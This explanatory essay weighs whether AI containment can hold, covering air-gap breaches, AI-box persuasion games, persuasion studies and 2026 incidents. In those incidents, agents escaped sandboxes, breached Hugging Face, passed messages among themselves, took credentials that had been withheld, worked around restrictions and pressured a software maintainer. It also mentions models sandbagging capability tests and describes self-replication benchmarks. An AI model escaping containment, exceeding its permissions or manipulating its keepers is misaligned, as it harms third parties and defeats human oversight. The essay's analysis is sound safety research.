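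In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that restricting what an AI can do is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He thinks the central problem is the one Arbital describes, that an AI could find plans people couldn't foresee or wouldn't recognise as dangerous. He expects that blocking such plans would take superhuman help, and he considers it extremely risky to get that help from other AIs that nobody has reason to trust.

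With an AI of roughly human ability, people have a better chance of at least noticing what it is doing. But an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven. A system that is only as good as a competent employee at most things may be far better than any human employee at finding software flaws, and a box designed for its average ability would be too weak. A developer who relies on a box that is safe up to some level of ability also has to know when the AI has passed that level, and Carlsmith also warns that an AI might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

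Carlsmith thinks containment still has some value above that level. Even if a superintelligence could find some way out, a stronger box would lower its chance of escaping and might make cooperation look better to it. Whether it would prefer to cooperate depends on what it wants and how much it would lose by trying to escape and failing.

What would people do with the time? Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to make society much better at handling AI risk, but can't take control from humanity given the precautions in place. He would put them to work on four main tasks:

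- research on giving AI systems safe motives, which he considers the most important use
- computer security, including proofs that widely used code has no exploitable flaws
- forecasts and tests of the danger from the next generation of AI
- negotiation and verification of agreements to slow AI development down

Some of this work would strengthen the container, which could extend the time available. On this view, a container that holds for two years might be very valuable, even if everyone expects it to fail in the third.

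However, the same AIs could speed up work on their successors. A developer who had two years of useful, contained AI might spend them building an AI that could not be contained, and the more capable the first AI, the faster this could go. The plan therefore needs developers who are willing to hold off on building more capable AI for a while, even with competitors close behind. Carlsmith says that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the edge of disaster and promises to brake at the last moment. He isn't sure that the world will get much use out of the sweet spot.

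### Confining the AI or protecting the world

Guillotine and the containers that Babcock and his co-authors proposed would confine an AI where it runs. In the RAND report's scenario, AIvan is already at large, and Alice and Bob protect themselves against it. The report is largely about this second kind of defence, protecting infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence.

An advantage of confinement at the source is that one organisation controls the building, the machines and the staff. But it does not protect against an AI that somebody else runs unconfined, or against a stolen copy of the weights. Better defences in the outside world could help against both, and against an AI that faithfully obeys a criminal or a hostile government. Confinement does not prevent such misuse if the criminal or government controls the confined system.

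The drawback is that so many things need protecting. Power grids, water supplies, weapons, laboratories and banks all have different owners, and an attacker can choose the weakest. Requiring several approvals for each dangerous action may suit a missile silo, but it is hard to see how to apply this to every connected car.

Upgrading defences also takes time. After the discoveries of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both companies are wealthy and have strong reasons to hurry, and they are replacing one primitive for which approved standards already exist. A water company with old equipment and a small technical staff would probably take much longer. If AI improved gradually over a decade, defences might keep pace, but if it went from human level to far beyond it within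 months, most of the work would come too late.

AI could also shorten the work by checking and repairing code much faster than people can. Carlsmith lists computer security among the tasks for AIs in the sweet spot. The developers would first need to contain those AIs well enough to rely on their repairs, because an untrustworthy system could leave a flaw in the code to exploit later.

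## Whether isolation survives use

The two sides of the containment debate disagree about AI systems that people use. Hardly anyone on either side worries about a computer that sits under concrete with no cables and no visitors. But a working system needs spare parts, software updates, data and staff, and somebody has to read its answers. Pessimists think the system could escape through any of these, while people who want to engineer containment think there are few enough of them for an owner to guard.

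### What still crosses an air gap

An air gap removes every network connection to the outside, so anything that crosses it normally has to travel with a person or a piece of equipment. That is slow, and it gives a guard something to inspect.

A company that develops models behind an air gap still has to bring a lot across it. Training data comes in by the terabyte, and technicians bring in new disks and chips when old ones fail. The software also needs updates. Refusing them would keep out malicious updates, but it would also leave the machines with flaws that everyone else has fixed.

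Results also have to leave the isolated network, so someone regularly takes out material that the AI wrote and uses it in places that are not isolated.

### Breaches on the public record

In 2010, industrial equipment at an Iranian nuclear site began to malfunction for no apparent reason. According to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, investigators from Belarus found Stuxnet, a highly complex piece of malware, on the equipment.

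Most later cases involved spying. The security company ESET (2021) examined every publicly known software toolkit that attackers had built to cross an air gap and counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 crossed on USB drives, and about half could only carry information out. Attackers ran most of them remotely from a connected computer, but a few seem to have needed a collaborator on site. ESET knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents.

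Several of the toolkits were in use for many years before anyone exposed them. Security companies discover new malicious software largely from reports that their products send back, and a product on an isolated network can't send any. An air gap therefore makes a network harder to break into, but it also makes intruders harder to find. An ESET researcher said in the company's announcement of the survey that air gapping was "not a silver bullet", since it doesn't help against outdated systems or careless staff.

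TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that spies known as GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from air-gapped European government systems on at least three occasions. In June 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that intruders had spent nearly a decade inside an internal network they could not reach directly, with the earliest traces dating from 2016.

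That last network wasn't strictly air-gapped. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) explains that the victims, some in critical infrastructure, had cut it off from the internet but not from other systems that were online. The same was true of the sandboxes that OpenAI's agents left in July 2026. People call both arrangements isolated, so it helps to ask what a network is isolated from.

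Computers can also leak information through unintended physical emissions. Researchers have extracted data from isolated machines this way in the laboratory many times, and governments set shielding standards, known as TEMPEST, to prevent it. ESET mentions alleged real-world attacks but found none that were confirmed. This is mildly reassuring, although such an attack would leave even less evidence than one using a USB drive.

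### From a spy outside to an AI inside

In most of these operations, an outsider first had to get a program onto an isolated machine. A contained AI is already running on one with the owner's permission, so it would only need to get data out.

The spies had it easier in other ways. They controlled a computer on the connected side and had colleagues waiting to receive whatever came out. An AI without outside contacts would have to rely on something that could act without further help, or on a person willing to act for it. The spies also attacked places where staff routinely moved drives between machines. The owner of a new AI facility could forbid this from the first day, though staff tend to return to old habits when a deadline is close.

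The size of the weights gives less protection against theft by portable drive than against theft over a network link, because one drive can hold a two-terabyte model.

Nobody knows how many air-gapped networks have never been breached, so the known breaches can't give a failure rate. They are good evidence that an air gap alone is not enough, because states with strong reasons to protect their networks have failed to do so. The failures came through a small number of crossings, and in all 17 toolkits an owner could have watched the crossing used.

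### The AI-box games

The other crossing is the person who talks to the AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought that a gatekeeper could simply keep saying no. He offered to play the AI in a text conversation, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay them if he failed to talk his way out. The rules, most of which he wrote down after the first two games, are roughly these:

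- The conversation lasts at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep taking part.
- The AI player may lie or manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that here it is.
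- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and David McFadzean played that July. Russell would have received $10 for holding out and McFadzean $20, but both let the AI out. People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games on those terms. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

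Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 AI box games, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore say that he and Yudkowsky both got out in many of their games but not all. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage then played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost both times. In one of those games, the stakes were $300 for playing and $750 if the AI got out. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, described giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had thought that losing was impossible.

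The gatekeeper refused to let the AI out in four of the five games with large sums involved. The one who gave in later wrote that he had decided in advance not to care about the money and wanted to see how Yudkowsky would do it, though he still supports boxing. These results suggest that a gatekeeper with a strong reason to refuse is much harder to persuade, but five games can't establish it. Outside a game, the gatekeeper would have far more to lose than a few thousand dollars, but the AI might be able to deliver the cure it was promising.

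We can't estimate from these games how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky got out in three of his five games. Even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, a standard 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. In fact, for the first games he accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and later he picked people who could afford to lose the money.

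Reporting is also selective, because a gatekeeper who wins by typing "no" for two hours has little to write about. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a player who lost as the AI mentions that the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. In comments on Datawitch's account, two readers said they had once won as gatekeepers, one of them easily, and a third wondered how many such wins go unreported. A fourth offered to bet between $10,000 and $100,000, at ten to one, that no human could get past him, and predicted that nobody would accept.

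Secrecy is another problem, because without the logs only the players can tell whether a gatekeeper was truly persuaded or just went along with the story. Yudkowsky kept his logs secret so that readers wouldn't look at the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. Datawitch did so because the players said personal things they would not have said in public. As a compromise, one reader suggested that a trusted third person read the log and answer a few questions about it. At least one pair of players has published a complete log.

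The rules also leave out much of the real problem. The gatekeeper doesn't lose by accepting dangerous blueprints from the AI, or if someone else, such as a night janitor, lets it out. But the rules make the task harder in another way, because the gatekeeper can't sleep on the decision or ask a colleague, as any sensible person would.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right to me. If the reports are honest, they refute the claim that a determined person can always say no, because a few determined people didn't. They don't show whether one keeper in two would give in or one in a thousand.

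### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

Nobody seems to have published an AI-box game with a language model as the boxed AI. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In this study of 120 people, participants made the decision that served a model's hidden goal 65.4% of the time, in tasks that included granting the model access to files. Much larger experiments have studied opinions and small everyday actions.

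*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with human persuaders. In its first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000.

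The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Containing a model behind a slow channel that carries only short messages should therefore remove most of the advantage that present models have over expert humans, though it would leave them as persuasive as a champion debater.

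Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts and arguments was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign, so a model's score on a test of opinion change may be a poor guide to whether it could get a keeper to act.

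Warnings help less than one might hope. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told shoppers that a chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored product, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed such products first. Seeing that an AI is unreliable may help more. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people who had seen this complied less over repeated interactions. A keeper can learn this way only if the AI makes mistakes that the keeper can notice.

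A keeper would also talk to the AI for much longer than 14 minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of one conversation's effect remained a month later, so some of a shift in opinion could last until the next conversation. But long exposure doesn't necessarily have a large effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot for 3,160 registered American voters. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some voters' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

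The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert method failed mainly because it had so few chances to bring up the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances, the subject never came up for 40% of the group.

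This should reassure a company whose engineers use a contained AI for ordinary work all day, because an AI that kept bringing up its own release would soon attract attention. It is less reassuring where a gatekeeper's job is to hear the AI's requests, because the gatekeeper is in the same position as the group that had the open conversation.

### An opinion and a duty

None of the people in these experiments had promised to refuse. They gave up nothing by agreeing a little more with a policy, and signing a petition takes a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting willing people to do something easy. A keeper who opens the box breaks a rule they accepted in advance, may lose their job, and may believe they are endangering everyone they know.

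An average can also mislead, because the AI needs only one keeper to give way. Suppose that keepers' readiness to open the box is normally distributed, and that only those more than three standard deviations above the average would open it. That is about 1 keeper in 740. If a conversation raised every keeper's readiness by 0.36 standard deviations, about 1 in 240 would open it.

So an effect that hardly changes the typical keeper could triple the number who fail, while leaving failure rare. I wouldn't rely on either number, because the calculation assumes that an effect measured on welfare policy carries over to a breach of duty and is the same for everyone, and no experiment has tested that. The calculation is still a reason to choose keepers carefully, and the kind of staff vetting SL5 calls for might exclude some who already sympathise with the AI.

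### Three keepers

An owner can also require several people to agree. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommended this because persuasion is uncertain, and Yudkowsky proposed games with a committee of gatekeepers in 2002 but left it to others to play them. If each of three keepers gives way with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

As with Guillotine's seven administrators, though, the three keepers may not fail independently. A system that talks to all three can tell the third that the other two have already agreed. If they rely on the system for information about the situation, one convincing false report misleads them all.

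To see how much this matters, suppose that on 5% of occasions the AI finds an argument that would persuade any keeper with a probability of 90%. On the other 95%, each keeper gives way with a probability of 5.8%. A single keeper's overall chance of failing is still 10%:

5% × 90% + 95% × 5.8% ≈ 10%

But the chance that all three fail is now:

5% × (90%)³ + 95% × (5.8%)³ ≈ 3.7%

That is 37 times as high as before. An owner who tested the keepers one at a time couldn't tell the two cases apart, because they would measure 10% in both.

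Owners can try to make keepers more independent. One contributor to *AI in a box*, an online discussion, suggested choosing people with fervent and opposite beliefs, so that no appeal to a shared conviction would win them all over. This might work against a moral argument, but it wouldn't help much against false evidence. It seems better to let only one keeper talk to the AI. The other two would judge that keeper's written request using facts gathered without the AI's help, so the AI could reach them only through their colleague.

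Another model can serve as an adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues had a weaker model read the conversation and privately warn the user about signs of manipulation, which cut the manipulating model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warnings also made people follow honest advice less often, by 8.6 percentage points. A 30% failure rate would be terrible for a keeper, but the participants were members of the public with no training and no duty to refuse. The adviser might help an already suspicious keeper more, or not at all.

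A vote among the AI's keepers, however many there are, protects only the exits that require a vote. If three people must approve the AI's release but a single technician can plug in a drive, the AI would do better to try to persuade the technician.

### What would settle it

The equipment half of the question is easier to test. An owner could put a harmless dummy file on an air-gapped network where an AI is doing ordinary work, and hire an outside team to try to get the file out over a year of real repairs, updates and deliveries. The staff shouldn't know which year the test is running.

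Testing the human half would require a properly run AI-box game. A language model would play the prisoner, and the keepers would be people trained for the job, assigned at random, who would lose a substantial sum if they released it without good reason. Some games should include a good reason to release it, with a penalty for ignoring that reason. Otherwise a keeper could win by refusing to listen, but people have to listen to a system to use it. The researchers would announce every game in advance, publish every result and let an independent reader see the logs. They would compare games with one keeper to games with three, and long messages to short ones.

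If no keeper gave way in 300 games, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Supporting the figure of 0.1% for three keepers in the same way would take about 3,000 games, each with three keepers.

They would then have to repeat all of this with every new generation of models. If keepers released the models more often as the models improved, the pessimists would have evidence for their view long before anyone built a superintelligence. If the release rate stayed near zero through several generations, owners would have some reason to trust their keepers with the next one, though not with a system far more persuasive than any tested.

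## Whether present systems stay inside their test environments

No one can yet test containment on a superintelligence, but developers run their current models in sandboxes every day. In 2026, several developers published accounts of sandboxes that failed.

Nobody knows how common such failures are. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a count based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their most capable internal models. It listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by leaving a sandbox, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. It also doesn't include the total number of runs, which must be very large, since OpenAI alone later reviewed millions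 of its models' training and test runs.

### An escape on request

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox while following a simulated user's instructions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The sandbox was meant to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained access to the open internet and sent the message the user had asked for. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of how it had got out on several public but hard-to-find websites.

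Because the model was following an instruction when it escaped, the escape is evidence of what it could do, while the posts are evidence of what it tended to do. The posts could also have helped anyone who found them. Neither the escape nor the posts show that the model could reach Anthropic's internal services or its own weights, which Anthropic notes were on a separate system with stronger security. But the user had asked only for a message, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would have done if it had tried to reach the weights.

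Outside testers tried an early snapshot of the same model on other sandboxes. It was very good at escaping those with known software flaws or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it found no new way out. Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could produce. Even so, this is probably the best public evidence that careful engineering can contain a capable model.

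Anthropic also saw a few dozen significant incidents in its own daily use of the model, nearly all with early versions. In some, the model obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. In one, it posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to end a single test, and it shut down all similar tests for everyone.

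Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic has seen nothing as severe from the final version. It also admits that when it first let its staff use the early versions, it didn't know how risky they were, partly because its automated tests didn't imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

By Anthropic's measures, Mythos Preview was both its best-behaved model so far and probably its riskiest. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A lower rate of bad behaviour therefore doesn't by itself justify weaker containment.

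### How isolation failed at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent had a practice target to attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could request software packages from a shared internal service that could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to leave the sandbox, though nobody had told them to.

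The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training can't open the files its task requires. It tries to reach the internet through the shared service and fails. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access. |
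| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The service breaks down under the agents' activity. OpenAI takes it offline and begins repairs. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data. |
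| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an intruder has broken in. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

On July 17, between the announcement and the alert, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned only about a week after the break-in that its own agents had taken part in it.

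The alert that ended OpenAI's test came 54 days after the first internet access. The median for the ordinary break-ins that Mandiant investigated was 14 days. Records existed in OpenAI's case and people had seen some of them, whereas those who think a theft of weights could go unnoticed worry about missing records. A team elsewhere in the company had seen in May that agents were leaving one another messages on the service, but the leaders who handled the July breakdown didn't know this or why it mattered.

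The restart on July 7 also shows why noticing a failed escape attempt isn't enough. A keeper who detects an attempt and ends the run gives the AI one try. OpenAI instead closed the holes it had found and started again, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The attempts also weren't independent, because an agent that found a way forward told the others, so calculations that multiply the small chances of separate attempts don't apply.

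### Scale and motive

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside study that OpenAI had requested. (Ryan Greenblatt, the third author, had proposed egress limits for model weights two years earlier.)

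The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on July 28 that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

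On July 19, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security tools. OpenAI says none of this affected customers' data or its products.

OpenAI attributes the lengths the agents went to partly to the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. The researchers had trained the main model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

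Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents were sometimes rewarded when they got around a broken task by probing the computers they ran on, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model.

At first, OpenAI thought that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were looking for clues about how it would be graded. The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test used a different grading method from the one they had read about.

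The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one intended weakness in the practice target, though Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some declined to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined.

### A sandbox with a door and fewer guards

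In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". The environment was isolated in that an agent couldn't connect to an outside computer, but it wasn't air-gapped, because the service next to it could connect to one. Behind an air gap, that service would have had no outside connection either, and somebody would have had to inspect new software and bring it in. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on a sandbox with one guarded exit, but only indirect evidence about air gaps.

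OpenAI had also removed some of the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, the product instructions to stay within bounds, or a second model to review risky actions. In OpenAI's later experiments, giving agents a product's normal instructions and control software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

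A hundredfold reduction is large, but it might not be enough with so many agents. By a crude calculation, it would reduce the 700 attackers to seven. Those seven might have achieved much less without the others, or one of them might still have found the crucial flaw. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and they measure the models' behavior, which can change from one model to the next, rather than the strength of the containment.

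### What OpenAI says about weights

OpenAI reports that it had locked down the weights of the main research model's family by July 23. It found one more version on July 29 and shut that down too. It moved the weights into restricted storage, removed the copies in their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

The technical report does not say whether any agent reached a model's weights, tried to, or could have done so. It describes in detail the credentials, code and data that agents obtained, so the omission may mean only that there was nothing to report. But the agents had hundreds of secrets and administrator control of part of the research infrastructure, so an explicit statement would have been useful.

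The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte dataset, which agents copied from a Hugging Face user's account into OpenAI's own environment. A two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times as large and would have had to travel the other way. Moving that much data would have been harder to miss, but the agents had plenty of time. If they had reached such a model on May 26, a steady 3.4 megabits per second would have been enough to send it all out by July 19:

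2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 54 days ≈ 3.4 megabits per second

Nothing suggests that this happened. The calculation shows only that an egress limit works as a defense if somebody acts on the alarms while the limit is slowing the thief down.

### Repairs and an outside investigation

OpenAI removed the shared service from its test environment. It now requires stronger sandboxes for risky code and is adding a second, independent layer of network controls around them, so that one broken component shouldn't open a way out. It is also using its own models to look for holes. (Tighter control over access to weights is on the list as well.)

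Automated monitors now also read the reasoning of OpenAI's most capable models whenever those models use tools during trial-and-error training or tests. OpenAI expects the staff on duty to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the June 27 alert might well have ended the test, two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors by studying this incident, and it warns that future incidents may look different, so the monitors may not catch the next one as early. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

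The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and roughly 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents left messages. They took no payment apart from free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, and they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

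They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into anyone's systems, and whether the planned repairs would help. They also didn't study the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account on the questions that matter most for containment, including those about the weights.

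Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. Nobody could read so many transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to summarise them. They caught it making a number of errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators would not normally use a model involved in an attack to summarise the evidence, but the work would have taken far longer without its help.

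### Incidents with the internet already on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in the weeks after the July attack that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Further reports in October describe a different kind of failure, because the models already had internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute described one of these cases in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute said no harm resulted.

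The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

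Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases from the company's own tests and daily work in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Usually Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

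The testers in these cases had left internet access open, so no sandbox failed. The cases are evidence of how models behave when they can reach other people's computers. They also suggest why isolation is hard to maintain. Developers learn less about a product that will use the internet every day if they test it offline, so they always have a reason to allow access.

### Scores on copying weights

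Leaving a sandbox is a different ability from copying weights to another computer and running them there. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at UK AISI published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and other resources, getting weights out, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running for a long time. The five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but they succeeded at many components of replication and were improving quickly.

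UK AISI tested the components of self-replication separately, using simulated services where it could. A model that fails an essential component can't replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. In September 2025, *SOCK*, another benchmark, also found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication, including models' difficulty keeping track of what they had done.

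By the following spring, models were completing the whole sequence in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, let models attack practice machines with built-in weaknesses and try to start a working copy there. The table combines the paper's results with scores from the same study reported in Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* and on the website Live in the Future. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused.

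| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 36 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 47 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model's | 85 of 127 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 37 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 36 of 40 | 81% |
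| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 36 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | Not given | 33% |

The 81% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 installing a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model. It did not copy its own weights, which are on Anthropic's servers, because the test gave it no access to them. Only the two Qwen models in the table copied their own weights, which anybody can download. The larger of the two has 122 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 23 times as many.

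Qwen3.5 refused in 77 of its 124 runs and produced a working copy in nine, or 7% of the total. GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to about 15% when refusals count as failures. The refusals are reassuring about a model as its developer releases it, but less so about stolen or open weights, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away.

Among the larger Qwen model's runs without a refusal, 64% took control of the practice machine, 26% went on to find the weight files and 19% ended with a working copy, so breaking in was not the main obstacle.

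The most recent results come from Anthropic. In its simplified tests, which left out some security steps, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that when GLM-5.2 had to spread a model across eight machines on an isolated network, it reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other.

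Here too, the model that spread was a different, much smaller one, with eight billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of a two-terabyte model. Five runs is also a very small sample.

Small models also matter because they can run almost anywhere. The Anthropic researchers themselves set up a model with 26 billion weights on a group of cheap consumer devices, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second. A 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes at that speed, but such a model would not need a data center whose owner might notice it. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that the company thinks small models may be months away from being able to replicate on small devices.

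Getting at weights that the developer is trying to protect would be the most important step for a leading proprietary model. In the RepliBench tests, models could extract weights from simple security setups, but a leading developer's defences should be much stronger. Nobody seems to have published a case of a model getting past such defences.

### What each side can claim

People who expect containment to fail can point out that models well short of superintelligence have already left an environment that OpenAI had tested and considered highly isolated. The models got out through a service that OpenAI had provided partly to reduce contact with the internet. This fits the argument that designers can't list every weakness in advance. It also counts against the hope that people will switch off a misbehaving system, because OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

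The events of 2026 don't show that isolation is hopeless. No air gap failed in any of these cases, OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards, and the models that misbehaved in October's reports had internet access from the start. The events are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, except that it would presumably do better than these agents did.

Those who see containment as an engineering problem can reply that the failures had ordinary causes, such as a shared service with too much access and alarms that nobody followed up, and that most of the remedies are known. They can cite the patched sandbox that Mythos Preview did not escape. They can add that there is no public evidence of any model copying its own weights out of a leading developer's systems, though for OpenAI's incident they would be relying on a report that doesn't address the question.

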